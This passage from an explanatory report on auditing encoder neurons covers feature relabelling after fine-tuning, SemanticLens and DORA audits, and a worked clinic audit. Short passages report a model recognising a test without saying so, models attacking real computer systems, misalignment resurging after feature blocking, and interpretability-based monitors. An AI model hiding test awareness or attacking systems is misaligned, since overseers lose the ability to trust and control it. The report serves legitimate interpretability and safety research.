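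- **The features' meanings had changed.** The autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well, which makes this less likely. It doesn't rule it out, because good reconstruction shows only that the dictionary as a whole still fits.
- **Later layers had found a way around the block.** Misalignment returned even when those layers were frozen, so this can't be the whole explanation.
- **Other features in the same layer had taken over.** A new search found more features that could cause misalignment, and blocking these as well kept it consistently lower.

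The evidence favours the third explanation. The original labels may have stayed correct, but the list of features that mattered was no longer complete.

### When does an old label still hold?

If the encoder is frozen, a correct label for what activates a neuron stays correct for the same kinds of input. But the neuron's effect on the answer depends on the task head, so users have to measure it again for each new head.

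A neuron's label is more likely to remain accurate after fine-tuning if the training was short, used a low learning rate and drew on abilities the model already had. The differences between BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet show that these conditions don't guarantee it. A label that describes what activates a neuron may also stay accurate longer than one that describes the neuron's effect. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* compared weights before and after training. In later layers, the neurons' output vectors had changed three to five times as much as the weights that determine when the neurons activate.

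Fine-tuning normally keeps the neurons in the same positions, so anyone with both versions of a model can compare them one by one:

1. Run the same inputs through both versions, including inputs from the new task, and compute the correlation between each neuron's old and new activations. Comparing weights isn't enough, because changes in earlier layers also affect what a neuron receives.
2. Set any thresholds again. If a neuron's activations for three clips go from 1, 2 and 6 to 0.5, 1 and 3, the correlation is perfect, but a threshold of 4 that used to pick out the third clip now picks out nothing.
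3. Where the correlation is low, test the label again on new examples, with a score that falls both when the label is too narrow and when it is too broad.
4. Repeat the ablations with the new head.
5. Search all the neurons again for the class of interest, since others may have taken over.

The first step needs no labelled data. For an encoder like M2D, it could cover all 36,864 neurons, and people would then need to recheck only those that had changed.

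## What can an inspection of neurons establish about an untested use?

Once researchers have checked the labels of an encoder's neurons, they can audit the encoder by searching those labels for content that might cause trouble in a later use. Audits have found faults, including some nobody was looking for, but it is much harder to predict from an encoder's contents how a new system built on it will behave.

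### Searching a network by concept

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, built a tool that works like a search engine for neurons:

1. For each neuron, collect the 30 images that activate it most, and crop each one to the part responsible.
2. Encode the crops with a version of CLIP and average the results, which gives one vector per neuron.
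3. Encode a search term such as "watermark" with CLIP's text encoder, and rank the neurons by how similar their vectors are to it.
4. For a class of interest, trace the class's score back through the network to estimate how much each neuron contributes.

SemanticLens searched the neurons of ResNet50v2, an image network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best matches for "person" included one neuron that responds to hijabs and another that responds to dark skin. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text laid over photographs.

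The most detailed audit was of the class "ox". The team compared the neurons that contributed to this class with a list of ox-related terms, then looked at the images that most strongly activated the neurons that matched no term. One responded to Indian people, one to palm trees and one to watermarks. All three tend to appear in ImageNet's ox pictures, some of which show farmers ploughing. A search limited to the original list would have missed these neurons.

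To test whether Indian people, palm trees and carts affected the network's answers, the team used an image generator to make pictures of them without an ox. When a picture contained only one of the three, real ox photographs almost always got a higher "ox" score (AUC above 0.98). When all three appeared, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

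An image generator prompted for a man pulling a cart might sometimes add an ox, which would exaggerate the effect. A comparison with a second network, VGG-16, reduces this concern because both networks were tested on the same pictures. The audit had found palm-tree neurons contributing to "ox" only in the ResNet, and it correctly predicted a difference in behaviour: pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees affected the ResNet much more than VGG-16.

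The researchers then audited 26 more classes. In every class, some of the contributing neurons responded to the background or to something irrelevant, such as snow for shovels and children for screwdrivers. The dark-skin neuron contributed to the class "steel drum".

### Does removing the neurons repair the fault?

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Some of its neurons responded to red skin, blue plasters and rulers. The neurons for red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", so the network might miss a melanoma on reddened skin.

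The team tried two repairs. First, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-last layer, all labelled as responding to something irrelevant. Second, they retrained the network on edited data. They used the neurons' top images to find and delete the training images that contained plasters, rulers or red skin, then pasted such things at random onto the remaining images.

Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on clean images, from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanoma. The team then added plasters, rulers or a red tint to clean test images. Retraining had made the network substantially less sensitive to these changes, but removing the neurons had helped only slightly. After the removal, the tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%.

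The effect of the tint is odd, because the red-skin neurons count towards "not melanoma" and should have made those images easier to classify. The tint covers the lesion as well as the skin, so it probably also affects neurons that respond to the lesion's colour. If so, the test exaggerates how much the network relies on red skin in the background, but it also shows that the labels of 40 neurons revealed little about how the network responds to redness.

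Removal worked better in CLIP, where taking out the channels most sensitive to text eliminated nearly all of the damage from an added logo. This may be because a few channels carry most of the information about writing, while redness affects a great many neurons. Removing neurons also requires little more than the labels, whereas retraining requires computing power and the original training data, and people who use somebody else's encoder often have neither.

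### Looking for units that don't fit in

SemanticLens needs a collection of images. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, proposed a method that needs only the network. They reasoned that a watermark has little in common with animals or furniture, so a unit that detects watermarks should behave differently from most others in its layer. The method works like this:

1. Synthesise images that strongly activate each unit in a layer.
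2. Run each unit's images through the network and record how strongly they activate every unit in the layer, on average. This gives a list of numbers rᵢ for unit i.
3. Compute the distance between every two units as √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2), where cos is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite.
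4. Use a standard outlier-detection method to pick out the units that are far from most others.

To test this, the team trained a network on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then checked whether the ten output units for digits stood out. Across five outlier-detection methods, the average AUC was 0.76. It rose to 0.89 with a simpler distance between units, based only on their responses to each other's images. However, this was an easy test because white digits on a black background are very unlike photographs.

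The team also examined three ImageNet networks that people often reuse for other tasks: ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. The outliers included units that seem to detect Chinese or Latin text in watermarks. In ResNet18, the output units for "broom" and "safe" responded strongly to some of the same images, which had only a watermark in common.

An unusual neuron isn't necessarily harmful. Bykov and colleagues found that some outlier neurons had learned something distinctive and relevant to the task. A harmful influence may also be too common to look unusual. For example, if differences between hospitals affect most neurons in a pathology encoder, no single neuron will stand out because of them.

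### A missing neuron doesn't mean missing information

An audit shows that a network represents a concept if a neuron's label passes a test that would detect both kinds of error and the result holds on new data. Failing to find such a neuron doesn't show that the concept is absent.

Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron in ResNet50v2 for Angus or Hereford cattle, and suggested that this was a gap in the model's knowledge that more training data could fill. That may be right, but the search could have missed a neuron, because the averaged vector of a polysemantic neuron lies between its meanings and may match none of them. The method's labels also vary in quality. On three VGG networks, with a list of 1,344 concepts, they scored 0.39 to 0.46, compared with 0.49 to 0.58 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.2 for random labels.

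The information could also be spread over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. For example, suppose a head reads the activations of 100 neurons, and each neuron's average activation is 0.2 standard deviations higher for recordings from brand A than for recordings from brand B. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUC for one neuron is

Φ(0.2 / √2) = 0.56

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. Nobody would call this a brand A neuron. Now suppose the head adds up all 100 activations. The difference between the brands grows to 100 × 0.2 = 20. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √100 = 10, so the brands are now 20/10 = 2 standard deviations apart:

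| | One neuron | 100 independent neurons | 100 neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| AUC | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Recordings assigned to the right brand | 54% | 84% | 66% |

The last column is included because real neurons are rarely independent. Even small correlations reduce the benefit of adding neurons together, but the sum still separates the brands much better than any single neuron does.

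A more sensitive search wouldn't necessarily help. A search using 200 recordings from each brand and a Bonferroni correction for all 36,864 neurons in M2D would most likely find none of these 100 neurons.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, single language model neurons detected certain word pairs well, but the texts that activated those neurons most strongly hardly ever contained the pairs. Someone who looked only at these top texts would have missed what the neurons could detect. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the top text contained the right pair in 20.1% of cases. Whether a concept gets its own neuron may therefore depend partly on how many neurons the model has.

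A linear probe on all of the encoder's outputs is a better test of whether the encoder lacks a distinction than an inspection of individual neurons. If the probe can't distinguish Angus from Hereford cattle after training on plenty of labelled photographs, a linear head trained on similar photographs will probably fail too. A larger head or a fine-tuned encoder might still succeed.

### What if a neuron never fires during the audit?

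An audit can also miss a neuron's function because the right inputs are rare. Suppose a neuron stays inactive for all 10,000 clips in an audit. If it fires for a share p of clips in general, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0003, so we can be 95% confident that the neuron fires for at most about 0.03% of clips. In a million uses, that could still be 300 cases. Lowering the limit to one case in a million would take about three million clips with no activations.

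The calculation applies to one neuron chosen in advance and assumes that the clips are independent. To make the same claim about all of M2D's neurons at once, we would have to raise the limit to about 0.14%. If the 10,000 clips came from 100 long recordings, each cut into 100 similar pieces, the audit would be closer to a sample of 100 independent clips, and the limit for one neuron would be about 3%.

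The most important assumption is that the audit data resemble the data in the later use. Bykov and colleagues give the example of unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of a CLIP network. A synthesised image suggests that it responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the unit's top ImageNet images are of other things. Adding more ImageNet pictures wouldn't fix this. Synthesised images can reveal content that a dataset lacks, but they are better for suggesting a label than for confirming one.

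### Why the contents don't determine the behaviour

Even a complete and correct list of what an encoder represents wouldn't show how a new head will use those representations. A head can give a very selective neuron no weight. SemanticLens partly addresses this by estimating each neuron's contribution to a class, but that requires a class score, so it can't be done until the new head has been trained.

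The head's weights also depend on the new user's data. In the earlier example of the recorder's hum, suppose that one of the encoder's outputs is 1 when a recording contains the hum of brand A and 0 when it doesn't, and that several clinics train their own heads to detect the lung disease. If a is the share of sick patients that a clinic recorded with brand A, and b is the share of healthy ones, the ideal weight for the hum in a logistic head is

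ln[ a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)) ]

provided that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the hum is unrelated to the head's other inputs. Three clinics could get very different results from the same encoder:

| | Sick patients recorded with brand A | Healthy patients recorded with brand A | Weight for the hum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Clinic 2 | 90% | 10% | 4.4 |
| Clinic 3 | 20% | 60% | −1.8 |

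The hum has no effect in clinic 1, but counts as a sign of disease in clinic 2 and of health in clinic 3. An audit of the encoder could find the hum, but nobody could work out these weights without the clinics' data.

Combinations of concepts make prediction even harder. In the ox experiment, the people, palm trees and carts had little effect separately but a considerable effect together. The team's list of irrelevant concepts for this class had 19 different entries, which can form 969 groups of three. Testing every group would be possible for one class, but not for every class and every task that someone might later choose.

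### How Anthropic now judges such tools

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, has one of the best-known interpretability teams. For years, the team's main aim was to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

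One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that the company increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved, for instance after models attacked real computer systems.

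Some of the newer tools translate a model's activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be true. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. The researchers checked this with other methods.

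According to Lindsey, tools of this kind are now the basis of monitors for models in use, but they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

Unlike a one-time inspection, a monitor examines the model on the inputs it actually receives, so nobody has to guess them in advance. But these tools are for language models and would need adapting for an encoder like M2D, which doesn't produce text.

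### A worked audit of a reused encoder

Suppose a clinic wants to detect a lung disease from coughs, using M2D with a linear head. It has three brands of recorder. The following audit, with made-up results, combines an inspection of the encoder with tests of the finished system:

1. **Collect matched recordings.** The clinic lists things that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, such as the recorder, the room and the patient's sex. It records 200 patients' coughs on all three recorders at once, and also records some silence on each.
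2. **Inspect the neurons.** For each neuron, the clinic compares the activations that the same cough produces on different recorders. Using the same coughs rules out differences between patients. It applies the same cut-off to an untrained copy of M2D, and looks at the top clips of very active neurons that have no label.
3. **Probe all the outputs.** The clinic trains a linear probe to identify the recorder from M2D's 3,840 outputs and tests it on new patients. The probe is right 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A head could therefore use the recorder's identity, even if step 2 found no neuron for it.
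4. **Check the training data.** The clinic used brand A for 80% of its sick patients and 30% of its healthy ones. By the formula above, the ideal weight for brand A's hum would be 2.2, so the head has a strong incentive to use it.
5. **Test the finished system.** The clinic trains the head on its ordinary recordings, then runs it on the matched ones. For 30 of the 200 patients, the diagnosis depends on the recorder. That is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%.

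Steps 2 to 4 gave the clinic good reason to suspect the recorder, but only step 5 measured the harm. If no diagnosis had changed, the clinic could have tolerated the hum in the encoder, at least for these three recorders.

Other findings would call for other tests:

| Finding | Test of the finished system |
|---|---|
| A probe can identify the patient's sex, but no neuron clearly responds to it | Measure missed cases and false alarms separately for women and men |
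| Some "cough" neurons also respond to barking dogs | Play barks, slamming doors and throat-clearing, and count the false alarms |
| Several neurons respond to background speech | Mix the same speech into recordings of sick and healthy patients |
| Neither the neurons nor a probe distinguish wheezing from normal breathing | Test patients whose main symptom is wheezing |
| Many very active neurons have no clear label | Test a random sample of recordings from every room and shift |

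To fix the recorder problem, the clinic could train the head on all three recordings of each cough, with the same diagnosis for each. This may work only partly if the encoder is frozen, as it did for the yellow squares in Salman and colleagues' experiment. The clinic should repeat step 5 with new patients and, if possible, a fourth brand of recorder. It should do the same if it removes neurons, since the melanoma network remained sensitive after losing 40 of them.

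Once the system is in use, the clinic can monitor the activations of any neurons that responded to the recorders, much as Bu and Gandelsman tracked yellow cars and convertibles. A sudden change might mean that someone has bought a new recorder. But a new recorder might also affect other neurons and leave these activations unchanged, so the clinic should repeat the matched recordings whenever its equipment changes.
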